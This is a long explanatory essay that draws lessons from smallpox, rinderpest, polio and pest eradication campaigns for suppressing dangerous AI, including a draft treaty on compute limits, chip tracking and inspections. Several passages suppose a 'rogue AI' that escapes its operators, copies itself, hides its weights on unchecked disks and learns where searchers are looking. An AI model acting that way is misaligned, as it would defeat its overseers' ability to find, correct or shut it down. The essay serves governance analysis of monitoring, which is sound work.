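# Can dangerous AI be suppressed for decades? Lessons from campaigns to eradicate diseases and pests

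## What is eradication, and what would it mean to suppress dangerous AI?

Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection or pest to zero worldwide through deliberate effort. Health authorities have attempted it since at least 1907, when a campaign against hookworm began. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) counts two successes, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle, and there have been no more since. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed. Many others have only suppressed the infection or pest, at continuing expense.

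Some people who work on AI policy now want something comparable for AI. They fear that companies or governments will build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans, before anyone knows how to make it safe. They propose an international regime that would keep the number of such systems at zero for decades. A related worry is that AI systems could escape their operators' control and keep running and copying themselves. Preventing either outcome depends on monitoring, because someone has to find the forbidden project or the escaped copy in time to stop it. Campaigns against diseases and pests provide a long record of attempts to keep something at zero by searching for it.

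### From control to extinction

Public health workers use "eradication" more strictly than most people do. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, by Dowdle, sets out the definitions from the Dahlem Workshop, a 1997 meeting of specialists. These definitions depend on how far an effort reduces the threat, over what area, and whether the work must continue afterwards.

| Term | What the effort achieves | Must measures continue? | Dowdle's example |
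|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a level that people in the area accept | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination | Disease or infection falls to zero in one region | Yes | Measles |
| Eradication | Infection falls to zero worldwide, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Nothing remains to act against | None |

Dowdle further distinguishes eliminating a disease from eliminating an infection. A country can eliminate tetanus in newborns while the bacterium remains in its soil. Eliminating measles goes further, because the virus itself has stopped spreading within the country. Smallpox has been eradicated but is not extinct, since laboratories still hold the virus.

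For AI, the important distinction is between elimination and eradication, because a country can lose elimination. The United States eliminated measles in 2000, but the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew that status on 17 November 2026, the first such loss in 26 years according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026). By then the virus had circulated continuously for more than twelve months, and Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026) reports 5,412 American cases for the year. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said elimination is "not a trophy that is won once". Mexico and Bolivia lost their status on the same day as the United States, and a cheap and effective vaccine was available throughout.

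Eradication, unlike elimination, therefore allows everyone to stop after some years of intense effort. This matters because the last stage is so hard. Klepac and colleagues observe that campaigns near their end usually work to a deadline, since nobody can keep up the required intensity indefinitely. An effort to hold a threat at or near zero with no planned end, which might be called indefinite suppression, has no such deadline.

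### Reproduction number, reservoir, surveillance

Whether an infection spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected person causes. Above 1 the outbreak grows; below 1 it shrinks. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the number in a population where nobody has protection. If a share *p* of the population gains protection, from a vaccine for instance, the effective number becomes

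R = R₀ × (1 − *p*)

To bring R down to 1, a campaign has to protect a share of the population equal to 1 − 1/R₀. If one case would infect five people in an unprotected population, the campaign must protect 80 per cent of them. If one case would infect fifteen, it must protect 93 per cent. A campaign can therefore succeed without reaching everybody, which is a large part of why eradication is possible. The further R falls below 1, the faster cases decline. Starting from 1,000 cases, an R of 0.5 brings the expected count below one after ten rounds of infection, while an R of 0.75 takes twenty-five.

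The same formula explains how a successful vaccination campaign can lead to new outbreaks. As cases become rare, people see less reason to vaccinate their children, and *p* gradually falls. R rises back above 1, but with no cases, nobody notices until a traveller brings the virus in. Klepac and colleagues call the quiet interval a honeymoon period and cite the very large measles outbreaks that ended it in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

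A reservoir is a host, place or store in which the threat persists beyond the campaign's reach. Biologists disagree about its exact boundaries. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* starts from the population that somebody wants to protect and treats every other host population connected to it as a possible part of the reservoir. Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, defines it as an ecological system in which the agent survives indefinitely, including whatever hosts, insects and surroundings it needs to do so. Ashford's definition is more useful for judging a campaign because it identifies what the campaign would have to clear. The earlier paper adds that populations below a critical size tend to lose an infection by chance, but several of them can sustain it together by passing it back and forth. A searcher who rules out each population because it is too small to sustain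 the infection alone could therefore miss the reservoir.

Surveillance is the systematic search for signs of the threat. Besides finding the remaining cases, programmes also use it to map who has received the vaccine or drug, detect resistance, and locate the people still at risk. Dowdle says the tests must be sensitive enough to catch any infection that could still spread, and simple enough for poorly equipped laboratories to use. Surveillance can fail unnoticed when an infection spreads without producing the sign that searchers look for, which is called silent circulation. The standard example is polio, which paralyses only a small minority of the people it infects.

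### Two targets

"Suppressing dangerous AI" can mean either of two tasks, and the eradication record bears on them differently.

If a rogue AI already exists, meaning a system that keeps operating or spreading without the authorisation of anyone responsible for it, removing it is eradication in the proper sense. Each copy produces some average number of further copies, and the work is over when the last one is gone. The natural comparison is with the campaigns against smallpox, rinderpest and polio. A rogue AI could also have a reservoir, because a trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights, which can lie on a disk for years without running, much as a virus lies in a laboratory freezer. The system's need for computers that people own and power would help the searchers. Dowdle counts a similar dependence, that of a pathogen on human hosts, among three main indicators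 that a disease is eradicable. The other two are an intervention that interrupts transmission and a practical test for infection, and it is much less clear that defenders have either of those for software that can conceal itself.

Superintelligence, by contrast, does not exist yet, and keeping it that way is prevention. There are no cases to count and no reproduction number to push below 1. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which compares their draft treaty with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty contains a threat that already exists, while theirs aims to stop a threat from ever existing, and they hold that even one failure would be too many. That standard is stricter than any disease campaign's. Smallpox workers could miss thousands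 of cases and still win, because they could find them the next month and learn from the missed outbreaks where their methods were weak.

Prevention more closely resembles efforts to keep a threat out of a region that is free of it. Examples include measles vaccination in a country without measles, and the barrier that stops rabies from returning to western Europe's foxes from neighbouring countries, which Klepac and colleagues describe as a necessary sequel to eliminating it. Such efforts do not end, because the source of the threat remains outside the region. With superintelligence, the source would be the means of building it: specialised chips, published methods, and people who know how to use both. A regime that leaves these in the world has to keep watching them, so at best it achieves elimination, which has to be maintained.

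If prevention failed, the first problem would become the second. Scher and colleagues want to halt training before dangerous systems exist because, once they do, inspectors would have to police the running of AI as well as its creation. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025, and the weights of many were openly available. They judge it infeasible to stop people from using those models, so they would forbid only large amounts of further training on them, which is control in Dowdle's terms.

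### How one restraint regime would work

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft. It is about as detailed as any existing design, so it makes a good test case. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the regime through an Executive Council, with those two countries as its first members. A technical body under the council would do the daily work.

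The draft begins with a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetical steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model nearly as good as the best models of August 2025, took roughly three times as much computation to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead.

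The next step is to find the chips. Within 120 days each country must locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site open to inspection. Under favourable but realistic conditions, a cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster at the limit could enter the supervised range but would be very slow to reach anything forbidden. The drafters think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that sites with 10,000 probably are as well. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those they are confident of detecting, and to find these they depend on sales records, informants and the honesty of governments.

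New chips are easier to track because so few firms can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track every AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory where they could not do so would have to stop making AI chips. At the sites, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check that the chips were running only permitted models and not doing forbidden training. If the checks could not establish this, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The drafters thought this workable partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. Progress over the past year has made that assumption less certain.

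These controls would become less effective without a limit on research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which the largest cluster allowed to go undeclared could perform in a week. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose systems markedly more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Governments would monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, but are less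 sure that agencies would notice a few researchers trying a different approach on ordinary hardware.

The draft relies on national intelligence services, whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum, and challenge inspections to find anything missing from the declarations. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, up to twenty times a year. But the Council acts by consensus, so under the draft the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own spies, and then on sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware, all of which the draft expressly allows.

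The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues want its restrictions to hold, potentially for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One sign of that would be a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Any country may leave on twelve months' notice, provided it gives up or disables its large clusters. The drafters concede that maintaining the agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical".

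*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, describes their recommendation, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), under the plan the United States and China reach a deal in the late 2020s, train stronger systems at the same pace from the early 2030s, and pause in the mid-2030s, when the systems match top human experts. The group chose this delay over a longer one partly because it does not expect any such treaty to last forever.

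### Monitoring in December 2026

No government runs anything close to either plan. The closest American laws are state statutes on frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework, requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

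Until those audits begin, the state laws rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. This resembles what epidemiologists call passive surveillance, in which the authorities wait for clinics to send in reports instead of going door to door. Developers also need no permission to begin a training run, and California's law starts to apply at a hundred times the amount of computation that Scher and colleagues would ban outright.

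Outside evaluators working inside AI laboratories come closer to a real search than incident forms do, because they can look for problems that the company has not reported. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access like that of employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). However, these evaluators work only where a company has invited them and within limits it has agreed to, and a covert project would not invite them.

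The United States controls chip exports, though Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes the purpose as keeping the American advantage in AI. These controls affect who can buy chips but don't place inspectors in buyers' facilities. Some of the technology for a stricter system is also not ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls built into chips to take two to five years to develop, and their regime would need people on site until then.

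### Arguing from likeness

People who write about governing AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons, and much less often to germs or pests. Scher and colleagues take most of their precedents from arms control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Chassang, however, has drawn lessons for AI from antibiotic resistance.

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, examined four popular comparisons for AI: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer notes that such comparisons are already used to justify particular ways of governing AI, so a careless one can do harm. None of the four matches AI perfectly, but each is instructive. Which one fits best depends on facts about AI that may change. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can watch,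 an international structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If it is dangerous and also easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better guide. Vermeer also finds that things without a physical form are far harder to govern than physical things, which implies that model weights would be much harder to govern than chips.

Diseases and pests also need to be compared with AI one feature at a time, because some differences would make AI harder to suppress and others would make it easier. A government that wants a secret AI project can study the inspection procedures and hire people to plan around them, which a pathogen cannot do. Many states would also want superintelligence if they thought they could control it, whereas none wanted smallpox for the wealth it would bring. For both reasons, the disease record probably makes suppressing AI look easier than it would be. However, a large data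 centre is easier to spot than a virus, since one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The lessons about the people doing the searching should need the least adjustment, because in either case they have budgets to defend and governments to answer to, and they find it harder to justify the expense the longer they go without finding anything.

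## Which eradication campaigns succeeded, and why did others fail?

International campaigns have tried to eradicate eight well-known diseases since 1907. The first four attempts failed, the next two succeeded, and the other two are unfinished. The dates and explanations below come mainly from Klepac and colleagues and from *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign.

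| Disease | Campaign | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | From 1907 | Failed | Mass treatment made infections lighter but did not cure them |
| Yellow fever | From 1915 | Failed | The virus also lives in monkeys |
| Yaws | 1954–1967 | Failed | Organisers stopped penicillin treatment too early |
| Malaria | 1955–1969 | Failed | Parasites became resistant to drugs, and mosquitoes to insecticides |
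| Smallpox | 1959–1977 | Eradicated (declared 1980) | Stable vaccine, visible cases, no animal host |
| Rinderpest | 1961–2001 | Eradicated (declared 2011) | Heat-stable vaccine, delivered by people from herding communities |
| Guinea worm | From 1986 | Unfinished: 10 human cases in 2025 | Armed conflict, and infection in animals |
| Polio | From 1988 | Unfinished: 99 wild-virus cases in 2024 | Unseen infections, armed conflict, unvaccinated children |

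The malaria programme was the largest failure, despite spending more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975 and employing 500 to 600 international specialists. It applied much the same plan everywhere, did little research, and made little use of local communities. Klepac and colleagues contrast this with the smallpox and rinderpest campaigns, which kept changing their methods in response to results from the field. They are judging in hindsight, from a handful of campaigns that differed in many ways, and the biology of the diseases may have mattered more than the management.

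### How smallpox ended

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted smallpox eradication as a goal in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but provided little money for it. Seven years later, the campaign had made little progress. WHO was spending at least a fifth of its funds on malaria, and its Director-General, Marcelino Candau, did not believe that anyone could eradicate a disease. In 1966, after three days of debate, the member states approved a ten-year smallpox plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

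The smallpox plan called for vaccinating 80 per cent of the population in every country, but India reached that goal in 1973 and still had 88,114 cases that year. The goal had looked high enough. The formula 1 − 1/R₀ gives a threshold of 75 per cent immunity for an R₀ of four, and *Herd immunity* (Pennington 2021) cites estimates of 70 to 80 per cent for smallpox.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the disease, but this was far from true in India. Pennington notes that smallpox persisted among vaccinated populations mainly where people lived close together. If crowding raised R₀ from four to eight in one city district, that district would need 87.5 per cent immunity. At 80 per cent, each case would still infect 1.6 others on average, so the outbreak there would keep growing even if the national average met the target.

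Poor vaccine made the coverage figures even less reliable in the early years, because many of the people counted as vaccinated were not immune. When the programme had samples tested in 1967, perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine was seriously substandard. The programme wrote a production manual, sent advisers to laboratories in developing countries and arranged independent testing. By 1973 all the vaccine met the standard.

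The other half of the 1966 plan, surveillance and containment, is better known as ring vaccination. It targeted the people around known cases instead of the whole population. Every health centre sent in a weekly report, even if it had seen no smallpox. When a report mentioned a case, a team of two or three went there, vaccinated everyone in the immediate area and looked for more cases. They then did the same around each new case. This can push the reproduction number below 1 around an outbreak while much of the country remains unvaccinated, because it protects the people most likely to be infected next. Its weakness is that teams can't contain an outbreak that nobody reports.

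Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, describes how the campaign in West and Central Africa switched from mass vaccination to this method after about eighteen months. The campaign had five years to end transmission in 20 countries, and it reached zero cases on time and under budget. Foege concludes that the organisers did not know how to eradicate smallpox when they began and had to correct course.

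In India the reporting system was too slow for ring vaccination to work. Reports passed through a hierarchy of offices, each of which usually delayed them and sometimes changed them. The programme therefore stopped waiting for reports and sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in repeated ten-day sweeps. They aimed to reach 90 per cent of houses every two months. The early sweeps found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case just over eighteen months after the first sweep.

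Searchers elsewhere found ways to locate cases with less work. In Indonesia, a single worker could map outbreaks over a wide area by visiting schools and showing a picture of a child with smallpox. Children between 8 and 12 generally knew which houses had the disease and readily told the worker. In Ethiopia, during a civil war, searchers looked for cases at weekly markets. Somali officials refused to report cases until they had become epidemics, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977.

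Experts disagree about how much of this success came from searching for cases. Pennington denies that herd immunity (the protection that widespread immunity gives to everyone else) eradicated smallpox. Henderson, however, considered a reliable heat-stable vaccine and a better way of giving it even more important than surveillance and containment. A new two-pronged needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and a vaccinator could learn to use it in fifteen minutes. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance and containment. The two views are easier to reconcile if a good vaccine was enough in some places but countries as crowded as India also needed intensive searching.

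### What made smallpox an easy target

Smallpox was still a terrible disease to fight, but it had an unusual set of weaknesses:

- Anyone could recognise the rash, so searchers could simply ask people where the cases were.
- The virus had no animal host from which it could return to people.
- Patients were infectious for a short time and did not become long-term carriers.
- One successful vaccination gave long-lasting protection against every strain.
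- The freeze-dried vaccine lasted more than a month at 37°C, so vaccinators could take it to places without refrigerators.

Rinderpest shared most of these. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World*, which argues for eradicating a disease of sheep and goats, gives a similar list for both diseases. It adds that both spread only through close contact and that neither virus survived long in the environment.

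Henderson did not expect to find the same combination again. In August 1980, three months after WHO's member states had declared smallpox eradicated, specialists met in Washington to choose the next disease. Henderson and the virologist Frank Fenner gave the keynote speeches, and both said there was no suitable candidate. The organisers of later eradication meetings did not invite either of them. More than thirty years later, Henderson still said there was no suitable candidate except Guinea worm.

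### Rinderpest and the herders

Rinderpest, a cattle disease related to measles, killed about 90 per cent of the animals it infected. Vaccination quickly reduced it several times before a campaign finally eradicated it. *Cattle scourge no more* (Youde 2013) describes a campaign, planned by African governments in 1961, to vaccinate all cattle in 22 countries. By 1979 most of Africa was free of the disease. But the campaign had no extensive system for finding the remaining outbreaks, and governments ended vaccination too early because they thought they had won. The virus returned to many of the countries that had eliminated it.

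India cut outbreaks from 8,000 in 1956–57 to about 300 a year within a decade, but then could not get to zero because nobody was properly checking the quality of the vaccine or where vaccinators had used it. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* reports that mass vaccination in India reached only 40 to 50 per cent of animals. It also reports a suggestion that partial vaccination can be worse than none, because it may mask the disease and make surveillance less effective.

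The rinderpest vaccine of the 1960s was safe and gave lasting immunity, but it had to stay cold. In the 1980s researchers developed a version that lasted up to four weeks without refrigeration. By the late 1990s the virus survived mainly in southern Sudan and in parts of Ethiopia, Uganda and Somalia. *Rinderpest Eradication* (Mariner, House and colleagues, 2012) describes this region as having weak government, poor security and little infrastructure. Vaccinators from the cities had trouble working there. Herders suspected that the vaccine would make their animals ill, or that the visits would attract cattle thieves.

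The campaign responded by training people from the herding communities as community animal health workers, who could vaccinate animals and recognise and report disease. They knew when herds would move and could adjust their plans, and other herders trusted them. Youde quotes Mariner and colleagues' finding that such programmes made more than 80 per cent of animals immune, which was at least as good as the best government veterinary services achieved in areas that were easier to work in.

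They also made it possible to stop vaccinating everywhere. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System*, a study of rabies vaccination that reviews the earlier campaign, reports that mass vaccination had failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan. Those countries then concentrated on communities known to have the infection and eradicated it within a few years. As with smallpox in India, this depended on finding where the disease was.

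The Global Rinderpest Eradication Programme, which began in 1994, coordinated the final effort and set a deadline of 2010. Tom Olaka, a community animal health worker, identified the last known case in 2001, in a wild buffalo in a Kenyan national park. Vaccination ended in 2006, and governments formally declared the world free of rinderpest on 28 June 2011. Eradication took fifty years from the first African campaign, even though an effective vaccine was available for nearly all of that time.

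### The two unfinished campaigns

Polio has proved much harder to eradicate than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and children need several doses of vaccine. Klepac and colleagues add that the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can sometimes regain its ability to cause disease. The vaccine can therefore start outbreaks where too few children are immune.

WHO's member states launched the global polio campaign in 1988 and hoped to finish by 2000. Henderson called the decision emotional rather than rational, because it came without a plan or a budget. The Americas gave some reason for optimism, missing their own 1990 target by only about eight months. The worldwide target has slipped repeatedly. In 2024 the programme moved the date for certifying the end of wild polio to 2027, and the date for stopping outbreaks of type 2 vaccine-derived virus to 2029.

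Wild polio persists in two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan, down from more than a hundred in 1988. Together they had 12 cases in 2023 and 99 in 2024, and the number fell sharply in 2025. Polio's international spread has been an official global health emergency since May 2014, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* (2026). The emergency committee met for the 45th time in May 2026, and WHO again extended its recommendations for limiting the spread.

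Guinea worm has come closer to zero with much simpler tools. People catch this parasite by drinking water that contains infected water fleas, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. No vaccine or drug treatment exists, so the campaign relies on clean water, cloth filters, health education and case searches. These cut infections from 3.5 million in 1986 to 542 in 2012, though Henderson pointed out that the programme was by then 13 years past its target date. There were still 10 human cases in 2025, and infections in animals have become a late obstacle.

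### Pests and weeds: a larger sample

Eight diseases are too few to work out which conditions matter most, but there have been far more campaigns against invasive insects and weeds. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) collected 672 attempts to eradicate insects and related animals in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. It classed 395 as successes and 110 as failures, and the other 167 were unfinished or had no known outcome. The success rate was 78 per cent among programmes with a known result and 59 per cent among all attempts.

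Success became less likely as the infested area grew, with each tenfold increase dividing the odds by about 1.3. At that rate, a programme with an 80 per cent chance of clearing one square kilometre would have about a 58 per cent chance of clearing 10,000. Costs rose faster than the odds fell. The fitted line implies a cost of about $0.6 million for one square kilometre and $26 million for 10,000, in 2005 dollars. Failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones covering the same area, so underspending alone does not explain the failures.

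How easily people could detect the pest mattered far more than area. The odds of success were about eight times higher for species that were easy to detect, usually with a trap whose scent attracts only that species. Insects that bore into wood, where nobody sees them, were among the hardest to eradicate. Programmes that first detected a pest with targeted traps also did much better than those that found it by searching likely sites. But this difference disappeared when Tobin and colleagues excluded two species, the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly.

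The effect of area is easier to see for weeds. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (in Veitch and Clout's *Turning the tide*, 2002) followed 53 infestations that California tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

| Area at the start | Eradicated | Still under treatment | Share eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 36% |
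| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Even in the three successful projects above 100 hectares, the weeds were scattered, and less than one hectare in each needed treatment. Unfinished projects in the largest group had already taken an average of 42,751 working hours each, compared with 63 for a successful project in the smallest group. Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that money spent on keeping weeds out and finding them early brings the best return.

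The evidence for acting early is somewhat mixed. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, analysed 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, about half of which had succeeded. Campaigns were likely to succeed only if they began within about four years of the organism's arrival or detection. The same group's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns found a significant effect only for the infested area, not for reaction time. Both results make sense if delay matters mainly because it gives the pest time to spread. After ten years, a slow-moving weed may still be in one field, while a fly may have crossed a state.

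### Why the pest record looks so good

Much of the gap between a success rate of 78 per cent and two diseases out of eight comes from what people count as a success. Tobin and colleagues count the removal of one local population, even if the species thrives elsewhere and may come back. For diseases, this is called elimination. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967, so if each country counted as a separate programme, that one campaign would add 31 successes to the record. Polio would add about a hundred by the same standard.

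Pest controllers also have easier targets and can use harsher methods. They often begin soon after a species arrives, when it occupies a small area, whereas smallpox and malaria had been spreading among people for centuries. They can spray an orchard, cut down every host tree or poison a whole island. These methods keep improving. Veitch and Clout report that by 2002 teams in New Zealand were clearing rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times larger than the first ones they had cleared about forty years earlier.

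The figures also suffer from selection bias. Governments seldom try to eradicate a pest when the task looks hopeless, so few of the hardest cases enter the record. Agencies are also more willing to publicise successes than failures, and Tobin and colleagues accept that this has almost certainly inflated the success rate they report.

One way to check is to follow every programme that a single agency began. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell, 2012) does this for all 111 weed programmes that New Zealand's Department of Conservation started between 1998 and 2004. By 2008 four had succeeded and the department had given up on 21. Of the other 90, including the four successes, nearly half had not cleared a single infestation. Weeds are difficult to eradicate because their seeds can survive in the soil. Some of the unfinished programmes may yet succeed, so 4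 out of 111 is too low to treat as the final success rate, but it is far below 78 per cent.

Howell's study also suggests that a small infestation is an advantage only if staff know how far it has spread and keep returning to it. All four successful programmes covered less than a hectare, but many others just as small had failed to clear their weeds. Across the whole set, initial area did not predict progress, and the best predictor was which local office ran the programme. In 15 of the 21 abandoned programmes, staff had misjudged how far the weed had spread; one office found 131 new infestations in four years. Many offices did not return to every known site each year.

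Some campaigns that were declared successful may not have eradicated their target. Tobin and colleagues generally counted a pest as eradicated if nobody had found it for two or three generations. California used a similar legal standard to declare every one of several hundred fruit fly programmes successful. *From trickle to flood* contrasts that standard with stricter ecological ones, and argues that flies had established themselves in the state in numbers too low for traps to detect reliably.

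### Scoring the two AI targets

Veitch and Clout give a standard set of conditions for eradicating a pest. The organisers must plan properly and commit to finishing, their method must reach the entire population and remove it faster than it reproduces, and they must prevent re-entry. The disease campaigns suggest that searchers must also be able to recognise the threat, the measure must have a lasting effect, and local people must help. The table rates removing a rogue AI and preventing superintelligence against the conditions that depend most on the threat itself. The ratings are rough judgements.

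| Condition | Removing a rogue AI | Preventing superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers can recognise the threat | Partly met: it needs computing power but can disguise what it is doing | Partly met: large data centres are conspicuous, small projects are not |
| Work begins while the threat is small | Met only if someone notices the first copies | Met for now: no such system exists |
| The method reaches the whole threat | Poorly met: weights can sit on a disk that nobody checks | Poorly met: published methods and expertise remain |
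| Each measure gives lasting protection | Poorly met: a cleaned computer can run another copy | Poorly met: better methods weaken a compute threshold |
| Removal is faster than growth | Unknown: it depends on how fast the system copies itself | Does not apply: there is nothing yet to remove |
| Nothing can re-enter | Poorly met: another developer can lose control of another system | Poorly met: a country can leave the regime and start building |
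| People on the spot help | Largely met: most owners want intruders off their computers | Mixed: whistleblowers may help, but developers and governments can gain by concealing work |

A rogue AI on a few known machines would be roughly like a newly arrived insect, and past pest campaigns suggest that a fast response would have a fair chance of eradicating it. If it had already spread through many countries, polio would be the better comparison, but the AI would be harder to eradicate because it could learn where people were searching for it.

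Preventing superintelligence starts from a better position than eradicating a disease, since no superintelligent systems exist. But a ban could achieve only elimination, not permanent eradication, so inspections would have to continue, whereas smallpox vaccination could stop once the disease was eradicated.

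## How can monitors tell that a hidden threat is gone?

A smallpox searcher who checked every house in a village and found nobody with the rash could be fairly sure the village was free of the disease. Polio searchers cannot conclude this from an absence of paralysis, because so few infections cause it. The usual figure of one paralytic case per 200 infections applies to type 1 wild virus in people with no immunity; *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* gives about one in 1,000 for type 3 and one in 2,000 for type 2. Vaccinated people can also catch and spread the virus while protected from paralysis, so an even smaller share of infections is visible in a partly vaccinated country.

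If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of paralysing someone, the probability that *N* infections paralyse nobody is

(1 − 1/200)ᴺ

If health authorities hear about every paralysed child, the chance that 600 type 1 poliovirus infections go unnoticed is about 5 per cent. With the same reporting, it would take about 6,000 type 2 infections for the chance to fall that low. If the authorities hear about only half of the paralysed children, the chance that 600 type 1 infections go unnoticed rises to 22 per cent.

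A silent outbreak can also last a long time. If ten people catch the virus in each round of infection, and each round takes three weeks, the outbreak would take nearly three and a half years to reach 600 infections.

### Three years without a case

An outbreak as small as ten infections at a time will often die out by chance, so we can't use this arithmetic alone to tell when a place is free of polio. Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated the spread of the virus, including such chance events, in a population of 200,000. After two years without a case of paralysis, the probability that silent infection was continuing could still be as high as 38 per cent. It took more than three years without a case to be 95 per cent certain that the virus had died out locally. Even after five years, the risk of silent infection could be between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

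Three years without a detected case became the usual standard for certifying that a region is free of poliovirus. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* recounts that the Americas met this standard in 1994 and that the simulations supported it in theory. But the simulations assumed that surveillance would find every person paralysed by the virus.

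The *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2025), from the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, calls it highly unlikely that wild polio will stop spreading by the end of 2026. Even if it did, the wait required for certification means eradication could not be certified before 2029. The report also asks regions that already hold certificates to show that, besides finding no virus, they "would have detected WPV1 circulation, had that occurred" (WPV1 is type 1 wild virus).

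### Two silent years in Nigeria

By the middle of 2016, Nigeria had gone almost two years without a known case of wild polio, and WHO had taken it off the list of endemic countries. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* gave a 91 per cent probability in October 2015 that the virus had gone from Kano, the state with the most recent case. An earlier model put the probability for the whole country at 84 per cent, and gave a better than 99 per cent chance that any surviving virus would cause a detected case by the end of 2015.

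Nigeria recorded no wild polio cases in 2015, but the virus was still there. In July and August 2016 it paralysed four children in Borno, a north-eastern state with a long-running armed insurgency. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that its closest known relative was a virus last found in Borno in 2013. Poliovirus accumulates mutations as it spreads, so laboratories can estimate how long ago two strains diverged. The differences suggested that the virus had long been spreading undetected within the region, rather than arriving recently from abroad.

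During the previous two years, health workers had been unable to do effective polio work in about half of Borno's settlements, and they did none at all in areas that insurgents held. They found all four children with polio in places they could reach, but two of the families had come from places they could not. Two of the children had never been vaccinated against polio, and the other two had missed some doses.

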